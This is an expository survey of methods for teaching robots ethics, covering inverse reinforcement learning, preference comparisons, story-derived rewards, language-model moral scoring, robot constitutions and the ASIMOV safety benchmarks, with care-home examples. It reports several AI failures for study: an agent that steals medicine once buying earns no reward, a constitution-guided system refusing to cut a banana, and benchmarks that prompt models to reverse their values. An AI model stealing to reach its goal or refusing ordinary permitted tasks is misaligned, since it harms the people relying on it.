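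The same calculation has an uncomfortable result in a nursing home. If a robot has concluded that a resident with dementia is often confused, it has less reason to ask her anything. Someone would have to decide separately that it should ask her anyway.

### Why not just copy people?

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behavioural cloning. The robot records what a person does in each situation and trains a network to predict the action from the situation. This method works well as long as new situations resemble the recorded ones.

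Small mistakes put the robot in situations its demonstrations didn't cover. If each step carries a 1% chance of a slip, a task of 100 steps has a 63% chance of at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A nurse who never spills the medicine never demonstrates what to do after a spill, so the robot's next action after one is little better than a guess and may take it even further from what it was shown. Changes in the surroundings cause the same problem. In 2025, MIT News gave the example of a robot trained to take boxes off a shelf without knocking them over, which might fail at somebody's bookshelf that stands at a different angle. The usual remedy is to record new demonstrations and retrain the network, which is slow and needs an expert.

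A cloned policy also contains no information about what the behaviour was for. Suppose a nurse carries a cup of coffee around a laptop. A robot that copies her path learns only a curve across that table. If it learned instead that carrying liquids over laptops is bad, it could plan a safe path across any table.

### Working back from behaviour to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward function that would explain what people did. Researchers usually assume that the reward for a trajectory τ (a whole sequence of states and actions) is a weighted sum of its features. A feature is something the robot can measure, such as the number of steps or the number of laptops the cup passes over:

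R(τ) = θ · f(τ)

Here f(τ) is the list of feature counts and θ is the list of weights, which the robot has to find. It also needs an assumption about how people choose. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, use the standard one, which Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008. If actions have predictable results, it is

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

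where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all the trajectories the person could have taken. Each extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. People therefore tend to do what scores best, but they sometimes settle for something slightly worse and occasionally do something foolish.

The exponential comes from the principle of maximum entropy. Of the many probability distributions that would reproduce the demonstrators' average feature counts, the exponential one requires the fewest assumptions beyond those averages.

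To find the weights, the robot makes the demonstrations as probable as it can. If f̄ is the average feature count in the demonstrations, their average log-probability is

L(θ) = θ · f̄ − ln Z(θ)

The slope of ln Z(θ) turns out to be E[f], the average feature count that the model itself predicts with its current weights. The slope of L is therefore f̄ − E[f], and the robot improves its weights by taking small steps of size α in that direction:

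θ ← θ + α (f̄ − E[f])

If people cross laptops less often than the model predicts, the update increases the penalty for crossing them. The updates stop when the predicted feature counts match the observed ones.

### The coffee and the laptop

Matching the counts does not guarantee the right answer, as a small example shows. A robot can carry coffee straight over a laptop in 4 steps or around it in 6, and it has seen people go around nine times in ten. Let *w* be the penalty for passing over the laptop and *c* the cost of each step. Then

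R(over) = −w − 4c  and  R(around) = −6c

Dividing one probability by the other removes Z and leaves

P(around) / P(over) = exp(w − 2c) = 0.9 / 0.1 = 9

so w − 2c = ln 9 = 2.197. This is one equation with two unknowns. Perhaps people dislike extra steps and dislike endangering the laptop much more (c = 0.5, w = 3.197). Or perhaps they enjoy the walk and hardly care about the laptop (c = −1, w = 0.197). Nobody would take the second explanation seriously, but it fits the data exactly as well as the first. The two come apart only when the situation changes.

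| Situation | c = 0.5, w = 3.197 | c = −1, w = 0.197 |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop, going around takes 2 extra steps | 90% go around | 90% go around |
| Laptop, both routes equally long | 96% go around | 55% go around |
| Empty table, 4 steps or 10 | 95% take the short route | 0.2% take the short route |

The learning rule can easily settle on the worse explanation. Suppose the robot starts with *w* and *c* at zero, so it predicts that people will take each route half the time. It predicts 0.5 laptop crossings and 5 steps per trip, but observes 0.1 crossings and 5.8 steps. The first update raises *w* a little and lowers *c* by twice as much, and every later update keeps that ratio. Learning stops at about *w* = 0.44 and *c* = −0.88. The predicted feature counts then match the observed ones, but the robot has learned that people like walking. When the routes are equally long, it predicts that only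 61% of people will avoid the laptop.

Another thousand demonstrations at the same table would only measure the 2.197 more precisely. The robot could learn much more by asking whether the person would rather it took the 4-step or the 10-step route across an empty table. If the two explanations start out equally likely, the answer "4 steps" makes the first about 385 times as likely as the second. A question about the laptop with equally long routes would help much less, even though it seems more relevant. The answer "around" would shift the odds only to 1.75 to 1, because the robot would expect that answer under either explanation.

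*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) reached a related conclusion, that people's choices can reveal more about their preferences when they are themselves unsure of the facts than when the right choice is obvious. A nurse who calls a doctor for every obvious fracture reveals little about her priorities. But if she calls when she thinks the chance of a fracture is only 20%, she must consider a missed fracture at least four times as bad as a needless call.

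Inverse reinforcement learning can also use evidence from what people never do, such as forcing a tablet on a resident. If force was available and would often have been quicker, the fact that nobody used it implies a heavy penalty in the reward function. But if people go around the laptop ten times out of ten, the equation has no finite solution, and the data give only a minimum for *w*. Likewise, the robot learns that force is very bad but not whether anything could justify it.

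The weakest assumption is that people's mistakes are random. Russell gives the example of a chess player who loses, though not on purpose. Similarly, a nurse who skips washing her hands at the end of a double shift has not shown that she values saving three minutes over preventing an infection. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that even favouring simple explanations will not separate people's values from their irrationality.

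### Comparisons and corrections

Asking about the empty table is an example of learning from comparisons. The standard model is the Bradley–Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

This is the same assumption about choice as before, but with only two options. Like the Norm Learning Game, comparisons let the robot ask about actions nobody should demonstrate, for instance by showing two animations and asking which is worse.

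However, the person's answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the robot asks whether it should force the tablet on the resident or hide it in yoghurt, and the person picks the yoghurt, that choice doesn't show whether hiding the tablet is acceptable. For moral questions, the robot therefore needs to offer a third option, such as "neither", and to measure both actions against a fixed point, such as doing nothing.

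People can also correct the robot while it works. In the system that MIT News described, from researchers at MIT and the chipmaker NVIDIA, a user can nudge the arm, point at the right object or trace a path on a screen. That system uses the correction to steer the robot on the spot. Other systems learn from it by treating a push as a comparison, on the assumption that the person prefers the new path to the planned one:

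θ ← θ + α (f(new path) − f(planned path))

If somebody pushes the cup away from the laptop, the new path crosses the laptop one fewer time and takes two more steps. The update raises *w* by α and lowers *c* by 2α, the same combination that misled the robot before. The robot learns from the push where to go but has to guess why. Saying "Mind the laptop!" would give it the reason, provided it can connect the words to its reward function.

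### A game with one score

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the robot watches a person who behaves as if the robot were not there. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, also called an assistance game, the person and the robot both act and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state and both of their actions. Only the person knows the reward parameters θ. After each of the person's actions, the robot updates its beliefs about θ, then chooses the action with the highest expected reward given those beliefs.

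Because the score is shared, the robot aims for the person to get her coffee and has no reason to seek any for itself. The person also has a reason to teach. In their review of the field, *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) note that the other players in such games often actively teach and communicate. Someone who knew the robot was watching might first carry the cup straight across an empty table, then walk around the laptop. The first trip achieves nothing in itself, but it shows the robot that she does not enjoy extra steps.

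The game requires a person who knows what she wants and can show it reasonably well. It also has only two players, but a nursing home has many people who want different things. Russell accepts that robots would have to mediate between conflicting preferences, and that philosophers and social scientists have struggled with this problem for millennia.

A robot that takes its values from people also has nothing to check their answers against. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) illustrate this in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* with "Cake or Death", an example from an early paper by Abel and colleagues. An agent does not know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. It earns 1 point for baking if baking is right, and 3 points for killing if killing is right. It can also ask a companion first. Suppose each possibility is equally likely and a wrong choice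 earns nothing. On average, baking without asking earns 0.5 points, killing without asking earns 1.5, and asking first earns 2.

Abel and colleagues take it as a good sign that the agent asks. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that if the companion answers "kill", the model implies that killing three people is morally right. This problem is serious even if the example is a joke. Designers could prevent it by assigning zero probability to killing being right, but they would then be writing a moral rule in advance.

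### Early experiments with ethics

Between 2017 and 2022, several groups applied these methods to ethical problems. They used small simulated worlds, with computer programs in place of human teachers.

Ordinary human behaviour was the starting point for Wu and Lin (2017), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They assumed that most of what people do is ethical, whatever they happen to be doing, so a shopping robot could learn manners from people who are out jogging. Their method does not infer a whole reward function. It adds a bonus or penalty H to the robot's ordinary reward:

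- H = −c_n · D if the robot is more likely than people to take an action that people almost never take;
- H = +c_p · D if the robot is less likely than people to take an action that people usually take;
- H = 0 otherwise.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the robot's probabilities differ from people's, and the designer chooses c_n and c_p.

In one test, a robot crossed a ten-by-ten room to fetch milk. It earned 20 points for the milk and lost 1 for each step. The room also contained 16 babies, five of them crying, which the reward function did not account for. The robot could hurt a quiet baby or comfort a crying one by crossing its square. There were 48,620 shortest routes, so the robot had many ways to take the babies into account without adding steps. With ethics shaping, it learned to avoid more of the quiet babies and comfort more of the crying ones. It comforted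 more than the simulated people did, because it planned its whole route while they wandered at random. In a driving test, the same method greatly reduced the number of injured cats the car hit, with no significant change in collisions.

But the simulated people followed the right rule about babies 95% of the time because Wu and Lin had programmed them to, so the experiment could not test whether most human behaviour is ethical. On a ward where staff usually walk in without knocking, the formula would reward the robot for doing so too. Glazier and colleagues add that counting actions in this way is likely to produce many constraints that are not real, and that designers have to set the thresholds by hand.

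Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, inferred a reward function from demonstrations in the video game Pac-Man. Eating ghosts earns bonus points in the game, but they declared it wrong. Instead of giving the learner this rule, they showed it 100 demonstrations by a program that avoided eating ghosts but moved at random 3% of the time, to imitate human error. The learner inferred weights of +2.84 for eating a dot, +55.07 for winning, −970.59 for eating a ghost and −234.34 for losing (all divided by 1,000).

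A policy trained on those weights ate 0.03 ghosts per game and averaged 1,269 points, close to the maximum of 1,370 for a player who eats none. The behaviour was right, but the learned weights make eating a ghost about four times as bad as losing the game, while in the scores that produced the demonstrations it was at most twice as bad. The learner had found a different reward function that leads to similar play, as in the coffee example.

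The researchers then trained a second policy only to score points, and a program called an orchestrator to choose between the two policies at every step. The orchestrator learned to play for points until the ghosts became edible and then switch to the policy that spares them. Anyone watching can tell which policy is in control, but not why ghosts should be spared. The user sets a number λ, between 0 and 1, that determines how much the constraint counts. The agent ate many ghosts at 0.215 and almost none at 0.22, so a designer who set λ slightly wrong could get very different behavior.

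Glazier and colleagues wanted a robot to weigh penalties against its goals, as a driver might when deciding whether to break the speed limit in an emergency. They assume that the robot already knows the reward for the task, so it has to learn only the extra penalties that explain why people don't simply maximize that reward. This removes the ambiguity in the coffee example, because if the robot knows that c = 0.5, *w* can only be 3.197.

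They tested the method on a nine-by-nine grid where certain squares, colours and moves carried a 50-point penalty and one action in ten went wrong at random. With up to 100 demonstrations, it almost never inferred a constraint that did not exist. The learned penalties carried over to new grids, where a learner that started with them collected more reward and learned faster than one that started without them. A companion paper, *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021), presents learning the penalties as the first step towards making such trade-offs.

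The researchers did not count missed constraints, because a demonstration cannot show that a square is forbidden if no sensible route goes near it. Similarly, a nurse robot cannot learn from demonstrations that an act is wrong if the staff never had occasion to avoid it.

To handle disagreement among demonstrators, *MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) learns a separate reward function from each one, then uses comparisons to decide how much weight each should have. For each pair of trajectories, the system calculates how much each possible answer would rule out, and it asks about the pair whose less informative answer rules out the most. Applied to the two explanations of the coffee example, this test gives 0.48 to the question about the empty table, 0.25 to the one about equal routes and 0.10 to a repeat of the original choice.

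In the first experiment, six people were lost in a burning room, and the agent earned points only for using a fire extinguisher. It learned from 50 demonstrations to rescue people, and from 25 comparisons to put rescue first. It saved 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 of its 75 steps at the extinguisher. A method that learned everything from comparisons needed 1,000 of them, saved 5.62 people on average and spent about 12 steps at the extinguisher.

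A second experiment had one demonstrator who helped people and another who cleaned floors, while both avoided stepping on vases. With 25 comparisons, the agent could match many different balances between delivering packages, helping and cleaning. The researchers then removed the delivery task and gave 25 answers that always favoured breaking more vases. The agent still broke fewer and fewer, because no weighting of the demonstrators' reward functions could favour breakage. This protects against a malicious teacher, but only if every demonstrator avoids breaking vases. Random answers did more damage than malicious ones. When one answer in ten was random, the agent matched the intended balance much less closely, and real people may well be less consistent than that.

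MORAL also partly addresses an objection from Knoks and Slavkovik, who complain that a single reward function allows only one respect in which an action can be good or bad, although smoking, for example, is both pleasant and unhealthy. Keeping the demonstrators' rewards separate preserves some of that variety. The agent still could not explain what either reward stands for. Peschl and colleagues also accept that such methods cannot determine which values a machine ought to have.

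It is unclear how much these experiments show about ethics. Vishwanath and colleagues found that researchers in this area rarely share test settings and generally compare an ethical system with one that makes no attempt at ethics. Vishwanath and colleagues also had trouble seeing many of the examples as specifically ethical, rather than just as learning preferences or avoiding forbidden squares.

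### Telling the robot what matters

All of these methods depend on the robot measuring the right features. Suppose it counts steps but has no feature for laptops. To explain why people go around laptops nine times in ten, it has to conclude that c = −1.1, meaning that people like each extra step. It will then take the long way across an empty table. Uncertainty doesn't prevent this mistake, because the true explanation is not among the ones the robot considers.

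Robots' cameras record far more than any task requires, so researchers now often use large language models to select what matters. *Masked IRL* (2025), from MIT, combines demonstrations with spoken or written instructions. A person moves the robot's arm through the task, and a language model compares that path with the shortest one (Shipps, 2026, *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details*). It uses the difference to clarify the instruction, turning "stay close" into "stay close to the surface of the table". A language model then marks details of the scene as irrelevant, and training makes the reward function ignore them. The method needed nearly five times less demonstration data.

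In October 2026 a team from MIT and New York University led by Andreea Bobu published FLEX, which lets people edit the robot's features by correcting it in ordinary language. According to *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), words are the better way to convey which features matter, and demonstrations the better way to convey how much. When a person types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model makes up to three kinds of edit, in this order:

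1. *Add.* If no existing feature covers the complaint, it writes code for a new one, such as distance to the laptop.
2. *Generalise.* It works out the broader intention and widens the feature, so that distance to the laptop becomes distance to any electronic device.
3. *Mask.* It removes features that have no bearing on the task, such as distance to a wooden bowl.

The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations using maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, as in the coffee example. It will also avoid a phone on the table, although nobody mentioned phones.

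The team scored the resulting behaviour from 0 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best). In seven grid-world tests that called for different combinations of edits, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00. A system that could only add features scored 1.00 when the test required nothing else, but 0.59 when the test required it to generalise. Asking the language model to rewrite the whole list of features at once gave erratic results, from 0.64 to 0.99. Twelve volunteers also typed corrections to a simulated robot arm carrying coffee, a lit candle or a bowling ball. They rated FLEX significantly better than two rival systems at capturing what they meant. The team used a simulation because some of the rival systems made the real arm move erratically. The volunteers' corrections also worked when the team combined them with demonstrations recorded on a real arm.

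FLEX discards words that express degree. If someone types "Stay even further away from the laptop", it registers the laptop but not "even further". Moral language is full of such words, and the Brown group's scale from "frowned upon" to "forbidden" captures the differences in degree that FLEX leaves out.

The step from one laptop to all electronics comes from the language model, not from the user's behaviour. In *AI-assisted learning platform helps robots reason beyond literal commands* (Chu, 2026), researcher Nathan Dennler explains that language models have seen so many people write about ruined phones and computers that they pick up the idea that "liquids plus devices leads to things not working". Current practice thus uses what many people have written to fill the gaps in what one person shows the robot. The FLEX team finds that this works for widely held preferences but fails for personal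 or counterintuitive ones, such as that of a resident who wants her cup right beside the keyboard because she cannot reach any further.

Remembering each person's preferences might help with that. Liang, Kruk and colleagues found in 2026 that agents which store what they learn about a user, and take feedback through two channels, adapt to changing preferences faster than agents with no memory or only one channel. Such a robot could remember where this resident likes her cup, but it would still need another way to decide what to do if the laptop belonged to her neighbour.

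## The case for starting from the human record of text and video

Human writing and video include many examples of theft, lies, kindness and neglect. Some researchers therefore think a robot can get most of its moral education from this record, so that the people around the robot need only refine what it has already learned.

Malle (2015) points out in *Integrating robot ethics and machine morality* that children rarely hear abstract rules. They mostly hear concrete judgements, such as "That was naughty!", and gradually work out more general rules from them. Novels, films and everyday conversations are full of such judgements. Malle also considers whether children pick up norms as they learn to talk, so that learning what a thing is called includes learning what people may and may not do with it. If so, a program that learns language from text might acquire many norms along with the vocabulary.

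Malle therefore suggested that robots practise by constantly browsing "novels, conversations, movies". They would check their inferences by asking a crowd of people, and would also learn by interacting with people. But in the same paper Malle allows that a robot might need learning opportunities like a child's, perhaps even alongside children, to build a flexible network of norms. According to Sharkey, Russell would supplement live observation with vast amounts of written and filmed material about what people do and how others react. So the disagreement is mostly about how much a robot can learn before it meets anyone.

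### Turning stories into rewards

The computer scientists Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison tried to extract norms from stories. Their paper *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* argues, much as Malle does, that an agent should learn values because nobody could easily list them all. Riedl told Popular Science, in *How Can We Teach Morals To Robots?*, that AI has to be "enculturated", and that stories may be the most expedient way to do it because people have no user manual.

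Riedl had already built a system called Scheherazade, which, as the World Economic Forum (2016) reported, put together plausible sequences of events from story plots that it gathered from a crowd online. A second system, Quixote, turns stories into a reward function. Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl, in *Learning from Stories*, describe how it works:

1. Software groups sentences with similar meanings into events, such as "withdraw money", and discards sentences that fit no group.
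2. It arranges the events in a tree, where each path from the root is one acceptable story.
3. Somebody, or a language program, matches the events to actions the agent can perform.
4. The agent earns points whenever it moves on to the next event in the tree. An event that appears in more of the stories earns more points, and anything else costs a point.
5. The agent learns by trial and error which policy earns the most.

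The agent's state includes its place in the tree so that it can't collect points forever by walking in and out of the same building.

Harrison and colleagues tested Quixote in a small simulated town called Pharmacy World, where an agent had to bring medicine home and could either buy it or steal it. To buy the strong kind, it needed a prescription and money from the bank, and one medical examination in four failed to produce a prescription. The researchers wrote the 213 stories for this test themselves, and the stories produced a tree of 827 events. After 200,000 practice runs, the agent got a prescription and money and bought the strong medicine. If it couldn't get a prescription from either the clinic or the doctor's office, it bought the weak kind.

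The researchers also showed people recordings of different agents and asked which looked more humanlike. In 108 comparisons with an agent rewarded only for getting home with medicine, people chose Quixote's agent 74 times and the other 20 times. When they compared Quixote's agent with one modelled on human players, they chose Quixote's 14 times and the other 42 times, with 35 ties. Quixote's agent interrupted its search for a prescription to visit the bank, while people tend to finish one errand before starting another.

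The agent stole when the researchers deleted "withdraw money", "buy strong drugs" or "buy weak drugs" from the tree. Buying takes an extra step, because the agent has to ask for the item first, and it loses points for each extra step. Without a reward for buying, stealing scored higher. The agent also stole when the software matched "buy strong drugs" to both purchasing the medicine and picking it up, unless the reward for purchasing was high enough to make up for the extra step.

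So the agent had learned that buying earns points, but not that stealing is wrong. Storytellers also leave out what they consider obvious. Hardly anyone describing a nurse's evening round would mention that she didn't take money from the residents' purses, so a reward based on such stories would not cover theft.

According to Discover magazine, Riedl's AI also worked out how to steal medicine when the need was urgent and money was short, much as a person might break a rule for a good reason. But the experiment with deleted events suggests that an agent that can't pay may simply have no reason left not to steal.

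Riedl hoped that a much larger body of literature would filter out individual writers' biases. Sharkey notes that this assumes conformist stories will outweigh subversive ones, and that in the pharmacy experiment people still had to choose the scenario and set the rewards.

### Asking a language model

Language models offered a way to use far more text without writing a story for each task. The Moral Choice Machine, developed at the Technical University of Darmstadt, gives any action a moral score. It relies on sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. In its simplest form, the score for a question *q* such as "Should I kill time?" is

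score(q) = sim(q, "Yes, I should") − sim(q, "No, I should not")

where sim measures how alike two embeddings are. If the similarities were 0.60 and 0.45, the score would be +0.15. Nobody tells the program which acts are wrong. It still scores killing time as good and killing humans as bad, because people write about the two so differently.

In *Alfie*, Turan, Schramowski and colleagues (2020) connected this program to a talking robot head. Visitors could ask Alfie questions that began "Should I" or "Is it okay to". Alfie answered yes if the score was above 0.1, no if it was below −0.1, and otherwise gave a neutral answer, with a matching nod and facial expression. It occasionally asked whether the visitor agreed and stored the reply. Turan and colleagues proposed retraining Alfie on the disagreements and eventually having it explain its answers. Their design put text first and people's corrections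 second, as proponents of this view recommend, but the corrections had not yet changed Alfie's scores.

Another system, Delphi, is a language model that Jiang and colleagues trained on about 1.7 million explicit moral judgements to predict how people in the United States would judge an action described in a sentence. It could distinguish, for example, between helping a friend and helping a friend spread fake news. Jiang and colleagues report in a 2025 journal article that Delphi handled new situations better than off-the-shelf language models. But it had limited cultural awareness and pervasive biases. A care home outside the United States would have reason to doubt its judgements, and so might a US care home with residents from many countries.

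Delphi and the Moral Choice Machine only judge sentences, while a robot also has to notice what is happening around it and respond to it.

### Where skill and ethics sit in current robots

Many robots built in 2025 and 2026 divide the work between two large models. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction and produces motor commands. It learns mostly from demonstrations in which people steer a robot by remote control (teleoperation). This is a large-scale descendant of behavioural cloning. A second model, the planner, works out which steps a task needs and whether to take them.

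Google DeepMind first presented such a pair in *Gemini Robotics* (2025). *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the version the company released on 30 July 2026. Its action model can control a humanoid's whole body as it walks, crouches and picks things up with five-fingered hands. A smaller version that runs on the robot itself can adapt to a new two-armed body with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples.

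The planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, uses the action model as a tool. Hansen and Xu (2026) explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the planner talks to people, watches live video, gives the action model one step at a time and checks whether each step has worked. According to Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the planner is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model. The company trained the planner on the Gemini 3.5 data plus extra data about reasoning in physical settings.

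| Part of the robot | Where it comes from | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Action model | Mainly teleoperated demonstrations, added to a general model | Skill, such as how to grip, carry and pour |
| Planner | The general model's training data, plus examples of physical reasoning | Most of the moral judgement, such as what to do, refuse or ask about |
| Constitution | Rules that people write or a language model generates | Instructions against which the planner checks an action |
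| Motion limits and emergency stops | Engineers' settings | Limits on force, speed and distance from people |

Suppose a resident refuses her tablet. The planner has to recognise the refusal and decide how to respond. If it decides to put the tablet away, the action model produces the movement. Demonstrations mostly teach robots like these how to do things, while the planner learns what it ought to do from the human record.

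The division between planner and action model isn't strict. If every operator who demonstrates passing scissors offers the handle first, the action model will probably learn to do that too, even if nobody has ever written it down. Gentleness may be like this. A planner can learn that one should touch a frail person gently, but the action model has to produce the right pressure.

Developers also put safeguards between the parts. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) lists several, including two filters like Arkin's ethical governor. Safety Chip checks each proposed action against rules about time and order, blocks violations and prompts the planner again. CORE filters the commands that go to the motors.

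*Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares Google DeepMind's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier alone. The company's 1.5 models stop work when a person enters the robot's operating area, but it warns that this feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The 2026 model card tells users not to use the robotics models for safety-critical work such as healthcare, so under the company's own terms this planner should not run the medicine round.

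### Robot constitutions

A robot constitution is a set of rules in ordinary language that developers place at the start of a model's prompt so that the model can judge whether an instruction would violate them. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) generated such rules automatically, a process they compare to having nightmares. They began with ordinary photographs of homes and offices. One model proposed a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to the table, and another produced the altered picture. A language model then wrote good and bad instructions for the scene, and a rule to prevent the bad ones. One rule was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

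A program merged thousands of rules into shorter lists, leaving out repetitions and conflicts. In another step, called auto-amending, the language model generated an exception to a rule, amended the rule to cover it, and repeated the process. For example, Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, so a robot that followed it literally might refuse to perform life-saving surgery. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

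Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions on the ASIMOV Benchmark, a collection of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. They measured how often Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers matched people's. The best constitution scored 84.3%, averaged over two conditions: one in which the model worked normally, and one in which they prompted it to treat good as bad and bad as good but still obey its constitution.

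| Constitution | Normal | Values reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Two lines about what a good person would do, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Under normal conditions, the long constitution improved agreement by only about four points. The comparison also slightly disadvantaged the model without a constitution, because the researchers had to ask it a vaguer question. Two lines about being a good person improved agreement more, presumably because the model already had a fair idea of what a good person would do. The detailed rules mattered much more when something had corrupted the model's own values. They are also useful because people can read and change them. However, the best constitution is about 298,000 characters long, the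 length of a short novel, so few nursing-home managers would check all of it.

Stories were also a good source of rules. A constitution based on the language model's recall of science fiction averaged 83.6% after ten rounds of amendment, close to the score of the best constitution based on photographs.

Written rules still need interpretation. In a live demonstration, the system refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. It also rejected cutting an egg, which it classed as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues regard the banana refusal as a failure of common sense, but whether to cut an egg as a moral question on which people disagree. They think local groups should amend constitutions to suit their values.

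The medicine round raises a similar problem. One generated list of rules requires the robot always to prioritise people's safety and well-being, and also to obtain consent before acting. These rules conflict when a resident refuses a drug she needs. Rewriting both in terms of minimising harm could make matters worse, because a robot might conclude that forcing her to take the drug does less harm than a missed dose.

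### What the ASIMOV tests found

The same research group at Google DeepMind then built a harder benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, based partly on injury reports from about 100 American hospitals (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*). In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill in his mouth from his grandmother's pill case. The model has to identify the likely injury, say how severe it could be, and predict whether telling the grandmother would help.

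The leading models of September 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1) identified the type of injury in 319 written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. Scores were lower for judging actions, where the best models scored 74% on whether an action would make things safer and 66% on how severe the remaining danger would be. The models also recognised risks less well in video than in text, with a gap of 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5.

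Timing matters too, because a correct warning can come too late to stop a child who has already swallowed a pill. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment a robot could step in was within half a second of the human raters' answer in 56% of the videos.

Another part of the test gave models the limits of a particular robot body, such as a maximum load, and asked them to point to objects it could safely handle. The models broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Books and films contain little information about a particular robot's gripper. But Jindal and colleagues then trained a robotics model on 200 further human-checked examples with worked reasoning, and used reinforcement learning to penalise violations. Its violation rate fell below that of every major model they tested. This is good evidence that a small amount of teaching can refine what a model has learned from the record,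 at least for physical limits.

These results are for models more than a year old. The July 2026 release introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests planners while they direct an action model. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the planner has to refuse tasks that break operating limits, trigger a stop when a person comes too close, keep the action model away from tasks it probably can't do, and ask for human help when an instruction is ambiguous. Asking for help is close to what Russell wants from an uncertain robot. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 outperformed its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. It halted a humanoid when somebody approached and resumed work once the area was clear.

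An action model can carry out a safe plan unsafely. For example, a robot can put a cup on a shelf but damage something else on the way. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) therefore scores task completion and safety separately. Its simulated scenes contain no people, so it can't yet show how safely these models move around a frail resident.

### What living among people could still add

The human record can probably show a robot enough moral situations, although Malle and Scheutz suggested in 2014 that only life among people could do so. Sermanet and colleagues generated questions from hospital data that cover 338,265 cases for 2023 alone, far more than one robot could witness in a lifetime of nursing. A planner can also recognise the danger to the child with the pill without having encountered a child.

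The record is still an indirect form of human teaching, because people wrote the hospital reports and raters decided which answers counted as correct. These results are therefore evidence that a robot doesn't have to live among people, though it may still have to learn from them.

It is also unclear how much of this is ethics. Sharkey objects that researchers often call a robot's behaviour ethical when it has more to do with safety. Jindal and colleagues discarded scenarios on which their raters disagreed too much. This is sensible in a test of physical danger, but it removes many of the cases that people find morally hard. A planner may calculate exactly how dangerous a missed dose is and still be unable to determine whether to accept the resident's refusal.

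Supporters of raising robots among people can reply that text and film lack local norms. In an example from Sermanet and colleagues, a factory wants robots to freeze whenever people are around, while a hospital may need them to keep working close by. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing working robots, similarly notes that ASIMOV-Agentic does not settle what a specific robot may do at a specific site. *From bits to atoms* (2026), an October survey, concludes that general common sense is not enough for specialised settings.

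A manager could add some local norms to the constitution, such as "Wait for an answer before you open a bedroom door." But somebody has to notice a custom before writing it down. If the staff all know not to mention a resident's late husband at breakfast, the robot may learn this only when it mentions him and a nurse corrects it.

The record also contains no reactions to this robot. A film can show how a patient responds to a nurse who comes in at night, but a robot at the bedside may frighten her even if it copies the nurse perfectly. People also don't always hold robots to the norms they apply to each other. Malle's 2015 paper reports experiments on a dilemma in which killing one person would save four. In one result, 49% of participants judged the sacrifice wrong for a human, but only 13% judged it wrong for a robot. A robot that learned its norms only from stories about people would miss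 such differences.

Live teaching has its own dangers. Turan and colleagues recall a Microsoft chatbot that began to post racist messages after many exchanges with Twitter users. A nursing home would have to decide whose corrections its robot should accept, and would want something to check them against. The human record could serve this purpose, since it would give a planner good grounds to flag an instruction to hit a resident. But the planner might also flag a request from the resident who wants her cup beside the keyboard.

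## The case for writing ethical rules in advance, alone or combined with learning

A nursing home could also give its robot rules that corrections can't change, such as "Never use force to give medicine." A resident's daughter can read a rule this short, an engineer can check whether the software obeys it, and if it turns out to be a bad rule, the home knows who wrote it. The rule also applies from the robot's first day, before anyone has demonstrated or corrected anything.

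Learned ethics lacks most of these advantages. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) points out that bottom-up methods give no guarantee of what a system has learned, or of whether it would deliberately break a norm. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) notes that a system with no built-in account of ethical behaviour cannot ensure that the behaviour it learns is ethical.

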